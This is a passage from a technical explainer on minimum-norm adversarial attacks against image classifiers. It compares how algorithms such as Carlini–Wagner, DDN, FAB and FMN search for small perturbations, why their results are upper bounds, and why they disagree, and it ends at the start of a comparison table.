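# Why minimum-norm adversarial attacks disagree, and what taking the smallest result per sample achieves

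## What does a minimum-norm attack measure?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the change is often too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with photographs of unrelated subjects that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised correctly. Shifting the pixel values by well under 1% of their range made AlexNet classify them all as "ostrich".

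Researchers have since written many algorithms, called adversarial attacks, that search for such changes. They use them mostly to test how robust a model is. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the size of that change serves as a robustness score for the image. A larger score means the model is more robust on that image. But different attacks return different sizes for the same image and model, and whether that is a problem depends on what the size is taken to measure.

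A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one brightness per pixel, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The stored values run from 0 to 255, and software usually divides them by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1. We call the list $x$ and its length $d$. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$.

A classifier takes $x$ and computes one raw score, or logit, per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, and the model's answer is the class with the largest logit. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a list of $d$ numbers which, when added to $x$, gives some class other than the correct class $y$ the largest logit. The sum $x + \delta$ must also be an image, so each of its entries must stay between 0 and 1. Under this box constraint, a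 pixel value of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. The attacks discussed here are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute how each logit responds to each pixel.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Smallest" needs a ruler, and the field uses four, all written $\|\delta\|_p$:

- $\ell_0$ counts the entries that change: a few pixels, altered as much as one likes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count whole pixels, so a pixel whose red and blue both change counts once.
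- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes: a total allowance that may all go to a handful of pixels. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, describe it as a common stand-in for $\ell_0$ that is easier to optimise.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels each change a little.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change: every pixel may move, but none by more than the limit.

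The choice of norm greatly affects how perturbations compare in size. Adding 0.01 to all 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.01, an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.55 and an $\ell_1$ size of about 31. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in all three norms. The two perturbations are nearly the same size in $\ell_2$ but differ fiftyfold in $\ell_\infty$.

Some relations do hold between the norms. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, use the chain

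$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

from which it follows that the smallest adversarial change to an image is never larger in $\ell_\infty$ than in $\ell_2$, and never larger in $\ell_2$ than in $\ell_1$. Beyond that, little carries over. They construct a set of points that all lie at $\ell_2$ distance 1 from a curved decision boundary while their $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances vary, so images that look equally robust by one ruler can look quite unequal by another. A distance without its norm is meaningless, and attacks are only comparable within one norm.

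### The problem an attack tries to solve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the task in its usual form:

$$\min_{\delta} \ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The goal is to find the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image while keeping the image valid. The size of this perturbation, $\|\delta^\star\|_p$, is the minimal adversarial distance of $x$. If the model already misclassifies the unmodified image, the distance is zero.

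The first constraint is awkward for an algorithm, because "wrong class on top" is either true or false and offers no hint about which way to move. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, replace it with a condition on the logits,

$$L(x+\delta) = f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+\delta) < 0 .$$

$L$ is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It shrinks as the image approaches the decision boundary and becomes negative on the other side. Its gradient shows which pixel changes reduce it fastest.

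For a linear classifier with two classes one can simply write down the answer. Such a model computes $\langle w, x\rangle + b$ and picks the class by the sign, so its boundary is flat. Göpfert and colleagues give the distance to it as $|\langle w,x\rangle + b|$ divided by $\|w\|_\infty$, $\|w\|_2$ or $\|w\|_1$, for distances in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ respectively. Take an "image" of two pixels, $x = (0.7, 0.6)$, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -3$. The score is 1.5, and the minimal distances are $1.5/4 = 0.375$ in $\ell_1$, $1.5/5 = 0.30$ in $\ell_2$ and $1.5/7 \approx 0.21$ in $\ell_\infty$. (The formula ignores the box constraint, which happens not to bind here.)

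Deep networks have no such formula. They stack linear layers with a simple nonlinear function in between, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If we knew which ReLUs were passing their input through at the nearest misclassified image, the network would be linear there and the problem would be easy again. But we don't know this in advance, and a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a misclassified input exists within a given distance, which is the question an attack faces. Unless P equals NP, these results rule out a fast exact method that works on every network.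 They don't show that any particular image classifier is hard to attack, because they are worst-case results and the proofs use networks built for the purpose.

The problem is non-convex. The region of misclassified images around $x$ can have many pockets and bulges, each with its own nearest point. An algorithm that follows gradients improves its perturbation until no small step helps, which leaves it at a local optimum that may not be the closest point overall. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that their method would be exact for a convex loss but was only approximate for neural networks. Two attacks that start from different points or take different steps can easily end at different local optima.

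### Why the result is an upper bound

Suppose an attack returns a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size 0.55. If a single pass through the model shows that the perturbed image is misclassified, and its pixel values are valid, then the minimal adversarial distance is at most 0.55. This bound holds regardless of how the attack works or whether it converged.

If a second attack returns 0.40 for the same image, model and norm, it does not contradict the first result of 0.55, because both are upper bounds on the minimum distance. The second bound is tighter, but both attacks could still have missed a perturbation of size 0.10. If $d(x)$ is the distance an attack reports, then $d(x) \ge \|\delta^\star\|_p$, and we can't determine the size of the gap from the attack's output.

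A lower bound on the distance requires a proof that no smaller perturbation changes the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) is a tutorial on networks designed to make such proofs quick to compute. These networks limit how much any change to the input can change the output. Suppose the top logit leads by 2, and a perturbation can shift that lead by at most 10 times its size. Then no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the answer. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.40, the minimal distance lies between 0.2 and 0.40. For ordinary networks, a lower bound is usually unavailable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that provable methods often apply only to networks designed with them in mind, and that verifying other networks, even modestly sized ones, is often computationally infeasible.

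Marro and Lombardi measured how far attacks overshoot the true minimal distance on networks small enough to solve exactly. They took about 2,300 images each from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On each image they ran six attacks plus random noise, kept the nearest misclassified image that any of these found, and computed the true minimal $\ell_\infty$ distance with an exact solver. The distance to the nearest image found exceeded the true minimum by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. In the two settings that they plot image by image, no attack result falls below the exact value, as the upper-bound argument requires.

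This result is reassuring, but it has limits. The check took about 45,000 processor-core hours, and the solver still failed to find the optimum for about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. The results exclude these images, which may well be the difficult ones. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified at most 56% of clean images correctly, far below what a usable model achieves. Nobody can repeat the check on a large network, so we can only hope that the gap there is also a few percent.

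### Fixed budgets and robustness curves

Many evaluations instead use a fixed-budget attack, which is given a perturbation size $\varepsilon$ in advance, for instance 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, and searches within that limit for the image that the model gets most badly wrong. Nothing makes it stop near the decision boundary, since going deeper into the wrong class counts as an improvement. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2025) presents fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as opposite ends of a trade-off between a confident misclassification and a small perturbation.

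For each image, the attack either finds an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ or fails to. The robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. A success shows that the image's minimal distance is at most $\varepsilon$, but after a failure the distance may still be that small, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

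Minimum-norm attacks give more for the same run, because each image comes with its own distance. From these one draws the robustness curve, the share of images that survive at every possible budget:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\,[\,d(x) > \varepsilon\,] ,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Say an attack returns distances of 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.10 for five images, the zero being an image that the model gets wrong anyway. The curve starts at 80%, drops to 60% at $\varepsilon = 0.20$, to 40% at 0.40, to 20% at 0.70, and reaches zero at 1.10. Drawing it takes no more than sorting the distances. With a fixed-budget attack, as Carlini and colleagues point out, one has to run the attack again for every budget, or do a binary search over budgets for each image. (Göpfert and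 colleagues, who proposed the name, plot the error, so their curves rise where these fall.)

The curve also avoids the arbitrary choice of a single budget. Two models' curves can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues tested this on the models of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences at one reference budget per norm. Moving the budget away from the reference value changed the rank of nearly every defence, and 17 of them shifted by five places or more on CIFAR-10 in $\ell_2$.

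Because each measured distance is an upper bound on the true one, the measured curve lies on or above the true curve, whatever the attack. In the example, if the weaker attack's 0.55 replaces the 0.40, the curve is at 60% instead of 40% between those two budgets.

### Queries, restarts, targeted runs and gradient masking

Since a longer search tends to find smaller perturbations, comparisons between attacks have to account for how much computation each one uses. This is usually measured in queries. A query is either one forward pass, which computes the logits from an image, or one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A typical gradient step uses one of each, so 1,000 queries allow about 500 steps.

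A restart is another run of the same attack from a different starting point, often the original image plus random noise. It needs a fresh set of queries and may find a misclassified point closer to the original. A targeted run aims for one chosen wrong class, but any misclassification it produces counts here. On a ten-class problem, one can make nine targeted runs and keep the closest result. Carlini and Wagner regard the ordinary untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

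Gradient masking is a property of a model whose gradients are useless to an attack even though small adversarial perturbations exist. For example, if a model first rounds its input coarsely, changing a pixel slightly usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it stays at its starting point. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking makes adversarial examples harder to find without making the model more robust.

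### What loose distances do to a defence

A large distance can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor, and we can't tell which from the distance alone. Errors in the attack always make the model look more robust than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people may rely on such tests and deploy models that a better attack would easily fool.

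Stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that seemed robust. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of these completely and one partly.

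The corrections are much smaller for models that were trained on adversarial examples and do not depend on masking. Pintor and colleagues list three such CIFAR-10 models, whose claimed robust accuracy fell from 44.7% to 44.0%, from 67.9% to 66.4%, and from 62.5% to 59.5% in the best later evaluation.

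## How do the main attacks search for a small perturbation?

A minimum-norm attack must make the perturbation large enough to cross the decision boundary but otherwise as small as possible. Pintor and colleagues sort the gradient-based attacks by how they balance these goals. Soft-constraint attacks minimise a weighted sum of two terms, one for each goal. Projected-gradient attacks fix a maximum perturbation size, search within it, and then adjust it. Boundary attacks move along the decision boundary towards the original image.

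The two-pixel linear classifier from the previous section helps illustrate several of these algorithms. In that example, $x = (0.7, 0.6)$, the correct class leads by $L = 1.5$, the gradient of $L$ is $(3, 4)$, and the minimal $\ell_2$ distance is 0.30.

### Carlini–Wagner: a weighted sum

Carlini and Wagner replace the constrained problem with one expression to minimise. In its untargeted form it is

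$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(L(x+\delta),\, 0\big).$$

The second term is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, or zero once the model misclassifies the input. The paper states the attack for a chosen target class, where this term measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. The weight $c$ is the increase in squared distance that offsets a one-unit decrease in the second term.

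In the two-pixel example, $c = 0.1$ is too small, because the sum is lowest at $\delta = (-0.15, -0.20)$, which has size 0.25 and leaves the correct class ahead by 0.25. From $c = 0.12$ upwards, the minimum lies on the boundary, at distance 0.30, so a very large $c$ would do no harm here. It does harm on a deep network, because the first steps go wherever $L$ falls fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the descent can end far from the nearest boundary point. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but gave larger perturbations.

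The attack therefore searches for $c$ as well. It uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that still produces an error. For each value of $c$, it runs a full descent with Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each entry. To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, and optimises $w$ instead of $\delta$. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each when comparing loss functions. They also suggest several random starting points, drawn from a ball around the original image whose radius is the smallest distance found so far.

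The attack's result depends on finding a good weight, and the best weight differs greatly between images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports best values from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{5}$ on MNIST, a 65,000-fold range. Models trained on adversarial examples often needed higher values. Even the smallest $c$ that works may not give the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner report that its distance was within 5% of the best $c$'s distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

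The choice of loss also affects the size of the perturbation found. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, and the worst gave distances three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a class, which earlier attacks had used. Its gradient averaged $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the descent is therefore about 500,000 times too large when the descent reaches that example. The logit difference changes at a much steadier rate.

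The same method does not work directly for other norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm penalises only the largest entry, so gradient descent shrinks that entry while another grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold $\tau$, and multiply $\tau$ by 0.9 each time all entries are below it. For $\ell_0$, they run the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly and, after each run, freeze the pixel that contributed least to the error. They stop when the attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels.

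### DDN: a radius that shrinks and grows

Rony and colleagues designed DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, to do away with the weight. One rule chooses the direction of the perturbation and another its length. With $J$ for the cross-entropy loss of the correct class, which is high when the model is wrong, each step does the following:

1. Add a gradient step of fixed length: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\, \nabla J / \|\nabla J\|_2$.
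2. Update the radius: $\varepsilon \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ if the model misclassified the current image, and $\varepsilon \leftarrow (1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ if it did not.
3. Rescale $\delta$ to length exactly $\varepsilon$, add it to $x$, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

After a set number of steps, the attack returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error. Dividing the gradient by its length avoids the drawback of cross-entropy described above, because only the gradient's direction then matters.

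Suppose DDN starts on the two-pixel example with radius 1 and $\gamma = 0.05$. The model classifies the starting point correctly, so the radius grows to 1.05. It then shrinks for 24 steps to 0.307, and on the next step to 0.291, where the model is right again. From there the radius alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of steps multiplies it by $(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma) = 1 - \gamma^2 = 0.9975$, so the distance falls slowly from 0.307 towards 0.30. Rony and colleagues point to this as a built-in fine search, because each step is 5% but a pair changes the radius by only 0.25%.

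DDN relies on a starting radius and a factor $\gamma$ that suit the image. In this example, the radius can change by no more than 5% per step, so an image with a minimal distance of 0.1 would need more than 45 steps to reach that radius. With a budget of 100 steps, that leaves about half for improving the direction. This estimate follows from the update rule rather than from measurements, but it shows how a short run can return a distance above the minimum even when the attack is working as intended.

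Dropping the weight search makes an attack faster. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Carlini–Wagner and less than ten minutes with DDN.

### FAB: projecting onto a flat boundary

For a linear model, the nearest misclassified point has a formula. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, apply that formula repeatedly to a network that is only roughly linear. Their attack, FAB, works in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Near the current point $z$, it replaces the boundary between the correct class $y$ and each wrong class $l$ with a flat surface, a hyperplane, whose distance from $z$ is

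$$\frac{|f_l(z) - f_y(z)|}{\|\nabla f_l(z) - \nabla f_y(z)\|_q}.$$

Here $q$ stands for the dual norm, the one that the linear formula in the previous section pairs with $p$. One iteration then runs as follows:

1. Compute this distance for every wrong class and choose the nearest hyperplane.
2. Find the point on it closest to $z$, and the point on it closest to the original image $x$, counting only valid images in both cases.
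3. Move to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly so as to cross the real boundary.
4. If the model now errs, record the point if it is the closest so far, and go 10% of the way back towards $x$.

Steps 3 and 4 keep the distance small. Projecting only the current point would still find the boundary, but it would not pull the search back toward the original image. DeepFool, an earlier attack, works this way and stops at the first misclassified point it finds. Croce and Hein added their changes to DeepFool one at a time on an adversarially trained MNIST model, and each change helped strengthen the attack.

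The weight on the original image's projection is

$$\min\left\{\frac{\|\delta_z\|_p}{\|\delta_z\|_p + \|\delta_x\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\},$$

where $\delta_z$ and $\delta_x$ are the moves that take $z$ and $x$ to the hyperplane. Croce and Hein set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The weight is small when $z$ is already near the boundary, because the flat approximation holds only around $z$ and may be wrong back at $x$.

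On the two-pixel example, the first projection already gives the exact answer. On a network, FAB relies on the boundary being nearly flat over the distance it projects. Where the boundary curves, the projected point falls short or overshoots, and the next iteration has to correct the error with a new approximation. Croce and Hein observe that the results are often slightly off, so after the last iteration FAB uses three forward passes to search the line between its best point and $x$.

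FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all logits by a constant does not change its result. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanished. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a standard fixed-budget attack on the cross-entropy left 90.2% of images correctly classified, while FAB left 0.3%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the fixed-budget attack reduced accuracy to between 2.5% and 12.9%, depending on its step size.

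FAB's drawback is that it needs a gradient for every class. For ten classes, 100 iterations take about 200 forward and 1,000 backward passes. Computing every gradient is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein offer a targeted version that projects towards one chosen class at a time.

### FMN: estimating the radius

Pintor and colleagues combine DDN's changing radius with the distance estimate that FAB uses. Their attack, FMN (fast minimum-norm), uses the logit difference $L$ throughout, because cross-entropy flattens out when the model is very confident. The radius update depends on what has happened so far:

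- While no adversarial example has turned up, $\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + L / \|\nabla L\|_q$. This is the current size plus the estimated remaining distance to the boundary.
- If the attack has found one but the current image is classified correctly, $\varepsilon$ grows by a factor $1 + \gamma_k$.
- If the model misclassifies the current image, $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a factor $1 - \gamma_k$, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

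FMN then takes a gradient step of length $\alpha_k$ that lowers $L$, brings $\delta$ back to size $\varepsilon$ if it is larger, and clips the pixels. On the two-pixel example, the first radius is already exact, so FMN doesn't need the 24 shrinking steps that DDN takes.

Both $\gamma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ decline over the run along a cosine curve, from a starting value to a final one:

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right),$$

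where $k$ is the current step and $K$ the total. Large early steps let the search move around, and small late steps damp its oscillation across the boundary.

In FMN, only the step that limits $\delta$ to size $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm, so the attack works in four norms. In $\ell_\infty$, this step clips each entry to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$; in $\ell_2$, it scales the whole perturbation down; in $\ell_0$, it keeps the $\varepsilon$ entries with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero; and in $\ell_1$, it uses a standard projection algorithm. DDN is harder to extend to other norms because it always rescales the perturbation to exactly $\varepsilon$. Pintor and colleagues argue that in the sparse norms this stops the search from exploring nearby points.

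FMN depends on its step schedule. Pintor and colleagues say that it converges quickly to a good local optimum provided the steps become small enough and there are enough of them. A bad first estimate of the distance should matter less. If the gradient is unusually flat at the original image, the estimate comes out far too large, but the third rule cuts the radius back as soon as an adversarial example appears. (This is a reading of the algorithm, and it assumes that the gradient still points somewhere useful.)

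### Brendel–Bethge: starting from the wrong side

The attacks so far start at or near the original image and search outwards. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, usually far from the original. It finds the boundary with a binary search of up to ten steps on the line between the two images, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

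Each step solves a small optimisation problem. Among all moves no longer than a set limit, the trust region, it finds the one that ends closest to the original image while staying on the boundary and within the valid pixel range. It treats the boundary as locally flat. The size of the trust region is the walk's only setting. Brendel and colleagues derived solvers for all four norms. They argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, so a model whose gradients are useless around clean images may still be vulnerable to this attack.

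The attack needs a misclassified starting image. Random noise, another image, or the output of a different attack will usually do. Brendel and colleagues used the nearest differently classified image in their data. The starting image determines where on the boundary the walk begins. Every later step is local, so a poor start can lead to a poor local optimum. Brendel and colleagues repeated each attack five times per setting, which gives some protection against this. If the boundary bends within the trust region, the step leaves the boundary, and the region has to be smaller, which slows the walk.

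### ALMA and PDGD: adjusting the weight during the run

Carlini–Wagner is slow because it runs a complete descent for each trial weight. Two later attacks keep the weighted sum but change the weight at every step.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes ALMA, an attack that minimises the distance plus a penalty $P(h, \rho, \mu)$. Here $h$ is the correct class's lead divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which makes it independent of the logits' scale. The multiplier $\mu$ serves as the weight. At each step, ALMA computes the slope of $P$ at the current $h$ and moves $\mu$ towards it. The slope is larger than $\mu$ while the model classifies the image correctly and smaller once the image is misclassified, so $\mu$ rises until the image crosses the boundary and then falls, which lets the distance shrink.

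Textbook versions of this method update $\mu$ only after approximately solving the inner problem. Updating it at every step takes fewer queries but makes $\mu$ jump, and each jump enlarges the perturbation. Rony and colleagues therefore smooth $\mu$ with a moving average, which keeps 90% of the old value at each step in runs of 1,000 steps. On one MNIST image, the averaging reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

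ALMA needs a rough estimate of the final distance. It sets its step size so that the first step adds a chosen amount of distance, and Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of that estimate. The step size stays constant until the attack finds an adversarial example and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. If the attack finds none and $h$ stops improving, it raises $\rho$, which makes the penalty steeper. A steeper penalty helps to produce an error but increases the final distance.

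*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the search as a two-player game. One player changes the perturbation to lower $\lambda_1 \|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is a smooth loss on the logits. The other raises $\lambda_2$ while the model is right and lets it fall when the model errs. The update to $\lambda_2$ depends only on whether the model errs, so the smooth loss guides the perturbation without distorting $\lambda_2$. This basic version is called PDGD, for primal–dual gradient descent.

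PDGD works poorly with some norms. The $\ell_0$ norm has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show how to reduce the norm. The $\ell_1$ norm has a kink wherever an entry is zero, which slows gradient methods. In the convex case, the error after $T$ steps falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$, so reaching an error of 0.01 would take on the order of 10,000 steps instead of 100.

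PDPGD, the proximal version, takes the gradient step on the loss alone and handles the norm separately with a closed-form operation. For $\ell_1$, this operation moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. For $\ell_0$, it sets entries with magnitude below a threshold to zero and keeps the rest. If the fixed amount and the threshold are both 0.04, entries of 0.30, 0.05 and −0.02 become 0.26, 0.01 and 0 for $\ell_1$, and 0.30, 0.05 and 0 for $\ell_0$. Another variant groups the three colour values of each pixel, so it minimises the number of changed pixels.

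Both versions need the weight and the perturbation to change at compatible speeds. If the weight moves too slowly, the run can end before the attack has traded surplus confidence for a smaller distance. If it moves too fast, the image swings back and forth across the boundary. This is again an inference from the updates, though Matyasko and Chau smooth the weight with a moving average and choose the perturbation's learning rate by trial for each model and dataset.

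### σ-zero: counting changed entries smoothly

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, tackle the $\ell_0$ problem with an approximation that does have a useful gradient:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of an entry, and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09. The attack minimises $\hat{\ell}_0/d$ plus the correct class's lead, which again stops counting at zero. While the model is right, the lead has most of the influence on each step. Once the model is wrong, only $\hat{\ell}_0/d$ remains, so the attack starts removing changes. The attack doesn't need to search for a weight, although the factor $1/d$ could be seen as a weight fixed in advance.

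The smooth count leaves many entries tiny instead of zero, and the real $\ell_0$ norm would count each of them in full. After every gradient step, σ-zero sets to zero every entry smaller in magnitude than a threshold $\tau$. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model misclassifies the perturbed input, and falls otherwise. Each change to $\tau$ is 0.01 times the current step size, which decreases from 1 along a cosine curve.

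These defaults suit the 1,000 steps that Cinà and colleagues use. In a much shorter run, the threshold $\tau$ can hardly change. With an average step size of about one half, it would take roughly 60 steps to fall from 0.3 to zero, so a run of 20 steps could fail on an image that needs many small changes. Cinà and colleagues also count each colour value separately, while Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so their distances aren't comparable.

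### APGD: searching over fixed budgets

Running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets also gives a distance. The usual choice is APGD, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), also by Croce and Hein. It builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that worsens the model's answer, then moves the perturbation back inside the budget if the step took it outside. APGD adds momentum and, at set checkpoints, can halve the step size and return to the best point so far.

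To turn this into a minimum-norm attack, Rony and colleagues (in the ALMA paper) ran a binary search for each image. They started from a budget large enough for the attack always to succeed, tried a smaller one after a success and a larger one after a failure, and stopped at a precision of 0.01 in $\ell_2$. Halving an interval from 0 to 2 down to that precision takes eight complete runs. On CIFAR-10 the search averaged over 10,000 queries per image, compared with 2,000 for ALMA, DDN or FMN at 1,000 steps. (Scionis and colleagues have since built a version that adapts the budget within a single run.)

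A binary search also assumes that the attack succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists within the budget. Suppose the minimal distance is 0.4, but the attack happens to fail once, at budget 1. The search then looks only between 1 and 2 and never returns to smaller budgets, so its answer will be more than twice the true distance.

The effect of the step schedule depends on the model. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on three CIFAR-10 models with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For each model, all seven robust accuracies were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other. But on the defence with oversized logits, changing only the step size lowered PGD's result from 12.9% to 2.5%.

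### Why two sound attacks can end at different points

Two of these attacks can both work as designed and still return perturbations of different sizes for the same image, because they may move towards different wrong classes. Suppose class A's logit is 1 below the correct class's and class B's is 2 below, but the gap to A closes at a rate of 2 per unit of distance and the gap to B at a rate of 10. The estimated distances are then 1/2 = 0.5 for A and 2/10 = 0.2 for B. FAB compares these estimates and moves towards B. FMN and the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack follow the wrong class with the highest logit, so they start towards A and turn to B only if B's logit overtakes A's on the way.

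This example is inferred from the loss functions, but experiments give some support for the general point. Croce and Hein report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the version of FAB that targets the ten highest-scoring classes almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the standard version. On MNIST, the standard version almost always gave the lower accuracy. So the choice of class changes the outcome, and neither version is better on every dataset. The comparison isn't a clean test, since targeting several classes can also mean more runs per image.

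Two attacks that reach the same class can still settle in different local minima. Experiments with restarts show that this happens within a single attack. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with five $\ell_1$ budgets each, Croce and Hein found that going from 10 to 100 restarts of FAB lowered the average robust accuracy from 33.3% to 29.5%. In $\ell_2$ it fell only from 36.4% to 35.6%. The algorithm was the same each time, so the extra successes came from new starting points. (Some of these may have led to a different class, which the averages can't show.)

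It is fairly safe to infer that different algorithms also settle in different minima. Brendel–Bethge approaches the boundary from the misclassified side, which Carlini–Wagner enters only if its weight is too large. DDN and FMN can cross the boundary many times in one run, which lets them move along it, while a penalty attack with a steadily decreasing loss has less opportunity to do so. If the misclassified region bulges towards the original image in several places, there is no reason to expect these attacks to end at the same bulge.

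The attacks may also disagree because they stopped at different stages of the search, which is the best-tested of the explanations. Rony and colleagues ran several attacks for 100 steps and for 1,000. On MNIST, ALMA's median $\ell_2$ distance, averaged over four models, was more than a quarter larger than DDN's after 100 steps (2.38 against 1.86). After 1,000 steps both were 1.61, though the attacks could still have differed on individual images. On CIFAR-10, DDN's median fell only from 0.43 to 0.42, so it had made most of its progress within 100 steps.

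Taking more steps can shrink an attack's perturbations but make it succeed less often. In $\ell_1$ on ImageNet, FMN's median distance fell from 8.43 to 7.58 with the larger step budget, but its success rate also fell, from 94.3% to 93.9%, which surprised Rony and colleagues. This may be partly because FMN's cosine schedule stretches to fit the total number of steps. After 100 steps, a 1,000-step run still has step sizes close to their initial values, so it has taken a different path from a 100-step run. Cinà and colleagues also note in *AttackBench* that many implementations return the last point of the search, which may not be the closest adversarial example it found.

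## How is the per-sample minimum taken, and how is one attack scored against it?

When several attacks return different distances for the same image, the smallest one is the most useful, because all of them are upper bounds on the same unknown number. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the attack pool, meaning all the attacks, with their settings, that an evaluator runs on the same images. A restart or a targeted run counts as a further entry. If attack $a$ finds distance $d_a(x)$ for image $x$, the per-sample minimum is

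$$d^\star(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x).$$

This is the tightest upper bound that the pool provides. Scionis and colleagues call the robustness curve drawn from these minima the attack frontier.

The rest of this section uses the invented numbers below. They are the $\ell_2$ distances that three attacks found for each of five images, all of which the model classifies correctly before any attack.

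| | DDN | FAB | Carlini–Wagner | Per-sample minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
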